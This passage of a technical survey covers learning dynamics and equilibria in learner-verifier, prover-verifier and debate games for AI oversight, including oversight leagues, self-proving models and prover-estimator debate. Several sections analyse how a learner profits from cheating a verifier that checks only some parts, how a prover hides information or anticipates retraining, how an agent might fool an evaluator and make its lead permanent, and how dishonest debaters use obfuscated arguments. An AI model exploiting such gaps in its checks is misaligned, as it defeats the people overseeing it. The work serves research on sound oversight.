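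Convergence is also slower if each player learns only the payoff of the action it took. Fiegel and colleagues prove that in this case the root-mean-square gap of the current strategies can't be guaranteed to fall faster than T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/2) for averages. Near equilibrium, the opponent's strategy makes a player's options almost equally good, so each round reveals little about which is better. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the faster rate and 100 million at the slower one. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) recover the faster rate by letting each player see the other's actions. In a learner-verifier loop, this would mean showing the learner both the verdict and which parts the verifier checked.

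*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that some convergence rates are still unsettled even for these simple games. Games between neural networks are harder to analyze because their payoffs are generally neither convex nor concave in the weights. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves convergence for a wider class of "coherent" problems, including some non-convex ones, but developers have no easy way to check whether a large network's training problem belongs to this class.

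### Replying to a mixture of past opponents

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player chooses its best reply to the whole history of the opponent's actions. In the ten-part example, the verifier would check the three parts that have most often contained the flaw, and the learner would put the flaw in the part that the verifier has checked least often.

Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in every finite two-player zero-sum game. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) works out what happens in rock-paper-scissors if ties go to the first option. Both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After 900 rounds, the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 31%, 33% and 36%, close to the equilibrium of one third each. Both players then choose rock 61 times in a row. An opponent who knew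 this could win every one of those rounds, even though the averages are nearly right.

Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always falls at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refuted this for games in which an adversary may break ties. Wang found a game with ten options per player in which the rate is only t^(−1/3), with no ties after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) that the rate can be t^(−1/k) for any whole number k of at least 2, so no single negative power of t bounds the gap in every game. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. With 20 options per player, the rate can be as slow as t^(−1/4).

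Fictitious play may not converge outside zero-sum games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes Shapley's 1964 variation on rock-paper-scissors, in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium. Prover-verifier games like those Anil and colleagues study are not zero-sum either, since both players benefit when the verifier accepts a true "yes".

The double-oracle method replaces the history with a growing list of strategies for each player. It computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to the two lists, then finds each player's best reply to it among all possible strategies. If either reply does better than the equilibrium, the method adds it to that player's list and repeats. If neither does, the equilibrium also holds in the full game. The method never removes a strategy, so it must end on any finite zero-sum game, much as CEGIS does. In the ten-part example,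 the learner has 10 strategies and the verifier has 120, one for each set of three parts.

This depends on finding exact best replies. If the search misses a trick that would beat the current verifier, the method can stop too early, as CEGIS does when its verifier misses a counterexample. Training a neural network against a mixture of opponents finds a good reply, but rarely proves that no better one exists.

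### A fast follower and a slow leader

The players can also learn at different speeds. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) make the leader's steps shrink relative to the follower's, so that the follower has nearly finished adapting before the leader moves. The leader also accounts for how its move will change the follower's reply.

They prove that in zero-sum games, this process converges with probability 1 to a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where the leader can't gain from a small change once the follower has replied to it. The proof assumes that the follower's training leads to one stable reply for each position of the leader, wherever the training starts, and that this reply changes gradually as the leader moves. The leader's own training must also have a stable endpoint, the noise must average out, and both players' parameters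 must stay bounded. If the stability conditions hold only near an equilibrium, the process has to start near it. In games that are not zero-sum, the process may cycle or settle at a point that isn't a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that ordinary gradient steps converge if they start close to a suitable equilibrium and the ratio between the two components' learning speeds is fixed and large enough. Reaching an equilibrium in which the verifier leads would require the verifier to learn slowly and the prover to learn quickly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines such equilibria for prover-verifier games, and the next section examines which of them make the verifier sound.

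The game xy violates the main assumption. If the learner leads and x is positive, the verifier always does better with a larger y, so it has no best reply. Limiting y to between −1 and 1 creates a best reply, but that reply jumps from one end of the range to the other as x passes zero. Mescheder and colleagues found that having the two players learn at different speeds did not help in their version of the game.

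Subtracting a penalty of γy²/2 from the verifier's payoff fixes this. The verifier's best reply becomes y = x/γ, which changes gradually with x, and the learner then minimizes x²/(2γ), which is lowest at x = 0. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, even simultaneous steps reduce the distance to the equilibrium by an average of about 5% per step. Mescheder and colleagues penalize steep discriminators in a similar way. They prove that a GAN with this penalty converges if it starts near the equilibrium, the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and certain other conditions hold. On large image collections, training was stable with the penalty, but without it the generator soon collapsed to producing a narrow range of images.

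| Method | What settles | Convexity | Exact best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret learning | The average strategies | Required, in the convex-concave sense | Not required |
| Optimistic and extragradient steps | The current strategies | Required for the standard rates | Not required |
| Fictitious play | The average strategies | Automatic for mixtures over a finite list | Required |
| Double oracle | The final mixtures | Automatic for mixtures over a finite list | Required |
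| Fast follower, slow leader | The current strategies, at a local equilibrium | Only local curvature conditions | Not required, but the follower must nearly catch up |

### An inspection game that settles at 30%

A loop that settles may still accept most wrong answers. In the ten-part example, the only stable averages are a flaw that is equally likely to be in any part and a verifier that checks each part 30% of the time. The verifier then catches 30% of flaws whichever parts it checks, and the learner has a 30% chance of being caught wherever it puts the flaw. Neither can do better by changing, so the game is at equilibrium, but 70% of flawed answers pass. More training can't raise the 30% catch rate unless the verifier gets more checks or better ones.

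Now suppose the learner can also give an honest answer, which pays zero. Cheating earns a gain G if the verifier misses the flaw and costs a loss L if it catches it. The learner stops cheating only if

$$0.7\,G - 0.3\,L < 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad L > \tfrac{7}{3}\,G$$

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, cheating still earns 0.1 on average. With a loss of 3, it loses 0.2 on average. If the verifier could check five parts, any loss larger than the gain would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. RLVR often has no such loss, because a failed answer scores 0 whether it was honest or not. A learner that can't solve the problem then risks nothing by cheating, and cheating has a positive expected gain at any detection rate below 100%.

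A large enough loss deters cheating only while the verifier keeps checking at random. Once cheating stops, the newest answers contain no flaws, so retraining the verifier on them does nothing to keep its checks evenly spread. If it drifts towards checking the same three parts every time, the learner can cheat in the other seven without being caught, and the cycle can start again.

### Oversight leagues

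An oversight league is a proposed way to keep the verifier ahead of the learner. It trains an agent and an evaluator to exploit each other's weaknesses, each playing against both the newest version of its opponent and a mixture of past ones. The idea comes partly from AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II by playing against a league of versions of itself. The evaluator also trains against simulated future versions of the agent and on inputs altered to make it err. In addition, it learns to reject inputs that an optimiser has pushed to the highest possible rating, since these are likely to be unrealistic.

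The proposal assumes that nobody will be able to write down human values exactly, so the evaluator has to be an approximation. It also assumes that a capable enough agent can fool any fixed evaluator, and that human overseers can't improve fast enough to evaluate the agent themselves. The evaluator must be able to stay ahead of the agent, but by a small enough margin that the agent can keep learning from it. The proposal treats even a brief lead for the agent as catastrophic, because the agent could use it to make its advantage permanent.

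The idea that one side can lead the other assumes that a single scale of ability determines who can fool whom. Cycling games have no such scale, since a new verifier can beat the newest agent and still lose to a trick that an earlier agent used. Training against past agents reduces this risk, but the guarantees for it require exact best replies. In the inspection game, even the verifier's best strategy misses 70% of flaws, so keeping up with the agent is not enough if one undetected failure could be catastrophic.

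The standard the evaluator learns is also uncertain. The evaluator starts from a fixed set of examples that people have approved and learns mainly from the agent's attempts to fool it. Many standards fit those examples, so the agent and evaluator could settle on one that people would not have chosen.

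## Theory: which equilibria of a prover-verifier game give a sound verifier

A game can converge while the verifier still accepts false claims, as the inspection game did at a 30% catch rate. Anil and colleagues showed that whether a prover-verifier game's equilibria rule this out depends on who commits to a strategy first and whether the verifier already knows the question when it commits.

### The game and its eight orders of play

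The prover sees an input x, such as the image in the blue-plus task, and sends one message z. The verifier sees the message and as much of x as it can process, and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". If y is the correct answer, the players try to minimise these losses:

$$L_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, z)\big], \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(\text{yes} \mid x, z)\big]$$

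The players' interests conflict only when the correct answer is "no". Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier's possible strategies include one that is both complete and sound. The remaining question is whether the game will lead the verifier to use it.

A strategy is a rule for handling every input, which in practice means a network's weights. The players can choose their strategies at the same time or one after the other, and the input can arrive before, between or after their choices. That gives eight orders of play.

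| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, input | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, input, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both together, then input | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, input | No | No | The prover hides all information |
| Any order with the input before the verifier (four orders) | No | No | The verifier gives a fixed answer |

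The simplest failure is a verifier that always gives the same answer. If the verifier chooses its rule after the input arrives, it can choose "always answer yes" for an input whose answer is "yes". This rule has zero loss on that input, but its "yes" on the next input carries no information about the correct answer.

If the prover moves first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing about the answer. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half of all inputs, and the verifier can't judge them unaided. The verifier's best reply to each message is to answer "yes" with the probability that "yes" is correct given that message. These probabilities average one half whatever the prover does. The prover's loss is the average of their negative logarithms. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the loss is lowest when every message gets the same probability, and it then equals log 2, or about 0.69.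 If the messages revealed the answer, the verifier would be certain of "no" half the time and the prover's loss would be infinite. This result depends on the logarithm. A prover scored only on the average probability of "yes" would get one half from any set of messages, so it would gain nothing by hiding information.

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, the verifier may ignore the messages while the prover sends uninformative ones. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, as in the office where nobody handed in receipts.

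All three failures disappear if the verifier commits to a rule first, before it knows the input. If the rule is perfect, the prover's best reply is to send a convincing message whenever the answer is "yes", and the verifier's loss is zero. If some message would get a false claim accepted, the prover finds it and the loss is above zero. The loss is also above zero if the rule rejects some true claim whatever the prover sends. Since a perfect rule is available, the verifier's best choice has neither flaw. A protocol is therefore complete and sound if and only if it is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The argument holds only if the prover can find every message that would get a false claim accepted and every input has a positive probability, since an error on an input that never occurs doesn't add to the verifier's loss.

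These equilibria are only some of the game's Nash equilibria. Anil and colleagues therefore train both networks to look for a Nash equilibrium, which is easier, and then freeze the verifier and attack it to test whether they have found a good one.

### The Binary Erasure Channel

A good equilibrium is of little use if training never reaches it. Anil and colleagues prove a result about gradient descent for one very small game, the Binary Erasure Channel. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover always claims that it is 1. The prover has three kinds of message, which can be thought of as a proof, an admission and a blank. It can send the proof only if the input is 1, the admission only if the input is 0, and the blank in either case. The verifier sees only the message.

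Let a be the probability that the prover sends the proof when the input is 1, and b the probability that it sends the admission when the input is 0. The convergence proof assumes that the verifier learns so much faster than the prover that it has always fully adapted to the prover's current strategy. The proof also uses label smoothing, which keeps the verifier's probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. Without smoothing, a sound verifier would assign false claims probability 0, and the prover's average loss would be infinite whatever it did.

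The adapted verifier nearly always accepts a proof and nearly always rejects an admission. Apart from the smoothing, it accepts a blank with probability (1 − a)/(2 − a − b), the share of blanks that come from input 1. Writing q for these acceptance probabilities, the prover's loss, summed over the two inputs, is

$$L = -a\log q_{\text{proof}} - b\log q_{\text{adm}} - (2-a-b)\log q_{\text{blank}}$$

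If both players move together, the prover treats the q's as fixed, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \log\frac{q_{\text{blank}}}{q_{\text{proof}}} < 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \log\frac{q_{\text{blank}}}{q_{\text{adm}}} > 0$$

so a rises and b falls. Suppose the smoothing strength is 0.05 and both probabilities start at one half. The verifier then accepts 95% of proofs, 50% of blanks and 5% of admissions. The prover does better by proving true claims more often and by replacing admissions with blanks. But each proof it sends leaves fewer blanks from input 1, so blanks become more suspicious. By the time a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the verifier accepts only 15% of blanks. When a reaches 1, it accepts 5% of them, no more than of admissions. The prover now proves every true claim and can gain nothing on false ones, so training has reached the honest protocol.

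If the prover leads, it also counts the effect of its own choices on the verifier's treatment of blanks. The first gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = u - \log(1+u), \qquad u = \frac{1-b}{(1-a)+\lambda(2-a-b)}$$

where λ is the smoothing strength. Since log(1 + u) is always less than u for positive u, this gradient is positive, and a similar calculation shows that the gradient for b is positive too. Both probabilities fall to zero, and the prover ends up sending only blanks. At the starting point above, the gradient for a changes from −0.65 to +0.26. Hiding everything costs the prover 0.69 per input, compared with 1.57 under the honest protocol.

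In both cases the verifier learns faster than the prover, so learning speed doesn't explain the difference. The honest outcome depends on a short-sighted prover, one that ignores how its current messages will change the verifier. A prover that anticipated retraining would have a reason to withhold proofs even of true claims. The game is also unusually favorable to the verifier, because the prover cannot forge a proof.

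### From average loss to worst-case loss

Anil and colleagues' theorem requires a verifier that never makes a mistake. Hammond and Adam-Day object that this requirement gives up most of the power of interactive proofs. If a verifier must never accept a false claim, interactive proofs cover only the class NP, the problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that is quick to check. With a small chance of error and several rounds of messages, they cover PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger.

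A familiar puzzle shows how a random test can replace a certificate. A colour-blind verifier wants to know whether two balls differ in colour. It hides them behind its back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always tell. If the balls are identical, it can only guess, and its chance of answering 20 rounds correctly is about one in a million.

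Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1. The completeness error is the chance of rejecting a true claim from the intended prover, and the soundness error is the chance of accepting a false claim from the best possible liar, each on the worst input. A verifier that accepts all true claims and 60% of false ones is valid by this definition. If it uses fresh randomness each time, requiring it to accept a claim on ten runs in a row cuts the 60% to 0.6%.

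Their Proposition 7 states that once the verifier may make errors, verifier-leading equilibria and valid systems no longer match. In their example, the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the odd ones are true claims. The verifier always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8, and accepts message 0 with probability 3/8. A prover that sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones forms a valid system with this verifier. But the pair isn't an equilibrium, because the prover can get the false claim about input 2 accepted more often by sending message 2 instead of 0.

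An equilibrium can also be invalid. The half of the example meant to prove this doesn't work with the strategies as printed, because the prover would do better to send 1 than 3 on input 3, but a simpler case shows it. Suppose a verifier can choose either of two rules or any mixture of them. The first rule accepts every true claim and 60% of false ones. The second is perfect except on two inputs, each with probability 0.001, where it accepts a false claim 99% of the time and a true one 90% of the time. The verifier chooses the second rule because its average loss is about 0.005, against 0.46 for the first. But the second rule's worst error rates, 0.99 on false claims and 0.10 on true ones, add up to 1.09, so the system is invalid, and a prover that can steer towards the rare false claim will nearly always win.

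Hammond and Adam-Day fix this by changing the losses. The verifier now minimises the sum of its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false ones. The prover minimises the first error minus the second. The paper's Theorem 8 shows that a system is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of the new game. In the example, the sums are 0.6 and 1.09, so the first rule now gives the verifier the lower loss. The approximation is loose, because the theorem sets the tolerance so that the verifier is close enough to its best whenever its worst errors add up to less than 1, which is the definition of validity. The theorem therefore identifies a loss to train on, but it doesn't make a good verifier any easier to find.

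A sample can miss rare failures, so nobody can reliably measure the worst case from it. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training on average loss is enough if the sample's worst loss is close to the true worst loss and the strategy with the lowest average loss also nearly minimizes the sample's worst loss. They note that these conditions don't always hold. Alternatively, a third player can search for the true claim and the false claim that the other two handle worst. This leaves the equilibria unchanged, but somebody has to know which of the claims the third player invents are true.

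A Stackelberg equilibrium is also hard to find. Apart from the issue of learning speeds, computing the leader's exact update requires solving a system of equations with one unknown for each of the prover's parameters, which is infeasible for a large network. LOLA, an approximation that needs less computation, may fail to converge. Combining it with another method makes it converge to stable points, but only if training starts near one.

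### Written solutions and a perfect classifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) extend the game from yes-or-no questions to written solutions of maths problems. The prover is a language model rewarded for convincing solutions, which must be correct when it plays the helpful role and incorrect when it plays the sneaky role. The verifier scores each solution. They again prove that the game is at a verifier-leading equilibrium if and only if the helpful prover is always right and always believed, and the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of zero.

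This definition requires the prover to both solve and explain every problem. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates the two tasks. A fixed solver model produces a solution, and a faithful translator rewrites it so that the verifier can check it. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and argues for a different one. At equilibrium, the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts that answer if it is correct, and no argument for a wrong answer convinces the verifier. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator also argues for a wrong answer, and the theorem's reward is still higher the more convincing it is. Kim and Lee reverse this reward for wrong answers in their training runs.

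Both proofs take the verifier's lowest possible loss to be zero. Kim and Lee say this is because a perfect classifier is available. Both papers count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the answer key, so a perfect classifier would accept a right answer supported by nonsense. To do that, it would have to have the answers already, so it would not need a prover. The proofs would also work under Anil and colleagues' weaker assumption, which lets the verifier reject badly argued right answers. But some complete and sound verifier must still be available, and the theorems don't show that a small language model is one.

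The games can also be played only on questions that somebody can already answer, because the verifier learns from solutions marked right or wrong and the sneaky role's reward depends on the solution being wrong. Developers must hope that what the verifier learns carries over to other questions. Kirchner and colleagues list this among their limitations. They also acknowledge that language models can represent only some of the strategies in their theorem, and that training neural networks is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

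### When no sound verifier is available

Without a perfect verifier, a verifier-leading equilibrium can still exist, but it no longer implies soundness. Suppose the prover in the Binary Erasure Channel can forge a proof for 20% of false claims. It will forge one whenever it can, and five of every six proofs the verifier receives will be genuine. Ignoring smoothing, the verifier's best rule is to accept a proof with probability 5/6 and reject everything else. Neither player can improve on this, and the verifier accepts 17% of false claims.

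Repetition helps only if the prover's success at forging a proof varies from one attempt to the next. If each attempt to prove a false claim has an independent 20% chance of success, the verifier can ask for several new proofs, and the claim is unlikely to pass every time. If the prover can always forge a proof for the same fifth of false claims, those claims look exactly like true ones in every run. The verifier then accepts forgeries at the same rate as genuine proofs, so its rates of rejecting true claims and accepting these false ones add up to at least 1. Changing the loss function or the order of play can't help, because the message doesn't contain the information the verifier needs. The verifier has to get it elsewhere, for instance by examining the input.

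A learned verifier might still be sound on most problems. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines such a verifier as one that, for most problem statements from a given distribution, accepts no false reasoning, though it may reject some correct reasoning. This protects against a prover that chooses its arguments freely, but not against one that can also choose the problems.

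Learned verifiers have another complication if the prover reacts to their verdicts. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a verifier that learns from correct labels and then stays fixed. Every earlier verdict in a training transcript is correct, but in use the earlier verdicts are the verifier's own, so one false rejection can lead to transcripts unlike any in its training data. The paper constructs a generator that enters a "failure mode" after such a rejection. For this reason, the paper measures errors on the transcripts that result from the verifier's own verdicts, and one of its theorems also uses such transcripts for training.

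### A fixed verifier that is sound by design

For some tasks, people can write a sound verifier by hand and train only the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a self-proving model. Its example is a network that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and proves that its answer is right. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, the network could give the equation 18 − 12 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers. The equation then shows that any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide 6, so none can be larger than 6.

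Amit and colleagues' definition requires the model to give a correct answer and prove it with high probability on a random input, so the model may fail on some inputs. Soundness is a stronger requirement because it holds on every input and against every model, however the model was trained. When the model fails, the verifier therefore rejects the answer, except with a small probability that the verifier's designers know in advance.

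According to lecture slides from MIT, such a model can learn by imitating transcripts of successful proofs or by reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions. The second method is RLVR with a verifier that has no exploitable errors. If the permitted soundness error is 1%, a model that always gives wrong answers can't get more than 1% of them accepted, however long it trains. Amit and colleagues also prove convergence bounds under certain assumptions, but soundness doesn't depend on them, because poor training only produces a model whose proofs the verifier rejects. However, somebody must be able to state what a correct answer is and write a check for it.

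### A human verifier who makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what a person can certify who sometimes carries out a check wrongly. The person checks a language model's claim in rounds, rejects it at the first failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Let q be the highest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person executes it correctly. Even if every bungled check passes, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

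$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$$

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. If the claim is false, the evidence behaves like a gambler's money at fair or worse odds, so its chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 coin at such odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Zhang and colleagues prove this bound for every prover, including one that adapts its answers to the conversation.

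True claims must also pass these checks. The probability of accepting one is at least the product, over the rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. Longer reviews therefore reject more true claims. In one of the paper's examples, q is 0.2, the model always answers adequately, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points per round. Any review of 2 to 11 checks then keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%.

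When each check is weak, there may be no number of rounds that reliably both catches faults and accepts faultless work. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each round with 95% reliability. If only one requirement fails, each round has less than a 5% chance of exposing it. The organiser needs 62 rounds for a 95% chance of exposing the failure, but over that many rounds a faultless schedule is guaranteed only about a 4% chance of being accepted. Checking all 20 requirements once would work better.

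The method is most useful when each check tests the whole claim at once. To test whether AB = C for matrices A, B and C, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with multiplying the matrices directly, giving both the same total effort. Under their assumptions about mental load, the five tests meet a 5% limit on false acceptance, while direct multiplication slightly exceeds it at 6.2%. They have not measured how reliable either method is when people carry it out.

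The guarantee depends on q and c, which the user has to supply. The condition on c is hard to meet because it must hold after every possible conversation and for any answer the model has just given. If the model can find a kind of answer that the person always misreads, then c is zero, q̄ is 1, and a passed check is no evidence.

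## Theory: debate with a judge who makes mistakes

Most papers on the theory of debate study a zero-sum game in which one debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, tries to lead the judge to a flaw in it.

### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

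*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a classic way to do this. Alice claims that a long computation ends in "yes" and states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the computation can't run as Alice says. Bob picks that half, Alice states the memory contents at its midpoint, and they continue until a single step is left for the judge to check. A computation of 2ⁿ steps takes n rounds, so a million steps take 20.

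*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a logical circuit with s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. A judge with a 1% chance of misreading each bit would misread at least one of the 23 in about a fifth of debates.

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge decides the last step correctly. If the judge's errors are random, the debaters can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. But if the judge always approves one kind of wrong step, Alice can describe a false computation whose only flaw is a step of that kind. Bob can lead the judge to that step, but the judge will still approve it.

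Later theorems mostly avoid this problem by definition. They model the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers any question, and define the right answer as the output of a computation that consults it. Any mistake the judge makes consistently therefore counts as correct. Such a theorem can show that debate gives the verdict the judge would have reached by examining everything, but not that this verdict is true.

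### A flaw that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could exploit this in debates between people about physics problems, and called it the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into two subclaims, splits each of those in two, and so on ten times, giving 1,024 claims. Suppose also that exactly one of these is false and neither debater knows which. If Bob chooses branches at random, the debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. Otherwise the judge sees a true claim, and Alice wins.

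Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false statement F, she picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is false. She can defend each claim by the same method, and however many times she splits them, exactly one of the final claims is false.

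An honest argument of the same size has 1,024 true claims. To tell it apart from the flawed one with 95% confidence, a judge who checks claims at random has to check 973. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true claims would reject about ten of them when reading the whole argument, making the one real flaw hard to identify. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favour the honest side, a requirement they consider probably unreasonable.

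Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Alice claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this trick, because it looks so different from an honest proof. But for the physics questions they studied, they could always construct dishonest arguments that looked like honest ones.

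They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the conclusion is false. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can decide only problems in the complexity class MA, whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check with a randomised test. Later work has studied both small and robust arguments.

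### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes the first route and has Alice write out the whole argument:

1. Alice writes down every step of the computation.
2. Bob names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

Bob can find any flaw by going through the steps in order. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only as T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of questions for the judge doesn't grow with T. The same holds if Alice invents a plan, as long as it comes with a full justification.

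Human judges disagree with one another, so a second protocol treats each verdict as random. It handles every step in turn:

1. Alice states the probability that a judge would answer "yes" at this step.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together decide, with that probability, whether the step counts as "yes".
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute Alice's probability.
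4. If Bob stops it, many human raters answer the question. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to the stated probability, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the answer. In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters examine that study, and nobody has to check the rest of the review.

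The theorem requires that small changes in the judge's probabilities have a limited effect on the result. For a computation M, the judge O and any other judge O′, it assumes

$$\big|\Pr[M^{O}=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}=1]\big| < K\,\max_{z}\big|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\big|$$

where z ranges over all possible questions. The honest debater then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of human verdicts grows as K², whatever the length of the computation, but it can still be enormous. With K = 1, the constants in the printed protocol call for about 20 million verdicts on one disputed step, though the version that the authors checked in Lean uses different constants.

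The condition on K also shows which judging errors are harmless. If K is 5 and no probability is off by more than 2 percentage points, the final probability is off by less than 10 points. But the bound uses the largest error on any question. If the judge always answers even a single question wrongly, that error is 1, and the bound allows any result. The paper leaves open whether debate can work with a judge who is wrong on some subset of questions.

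*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises a more practical difficulty. The version of an argument that a human can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Debaters then have to split the problem up again, which brings back obfuscation.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true:

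1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and so what they imply for the claim above them. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
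5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's estimate for it.
6. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's first estimate matches Alice's answer. The stakes rise by a fixed factor ρ each round.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim is then 90% likely to be true, while the main claim is certainly false. Alice has to pick a subclaim and bet on whether Bob's 90% is too high or too low. Betting that it is too low gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages zero. The opposite bet also averages zero, so Alice can't expect to gain by hiding the flaw.

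Bob can use the same trick against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still say that one is false, which makes the conclusion look certainly wrong although each estimate is off by only 10 points. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. If a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4, because overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the supporting studies.

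If the argument is stable at every level and Alice can answer every subclaim, honesty earns Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d rounds, whatever Bob does. Against any strategy of Alice's, some Bob can hold the average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where Bob can make η smaller by computing more. This second half doesn't require stability. If an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, so it loses usefulness but doesn't approve wrong answers. Bob's work grows as 2^(3q) with the number q of subclaims per split, a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

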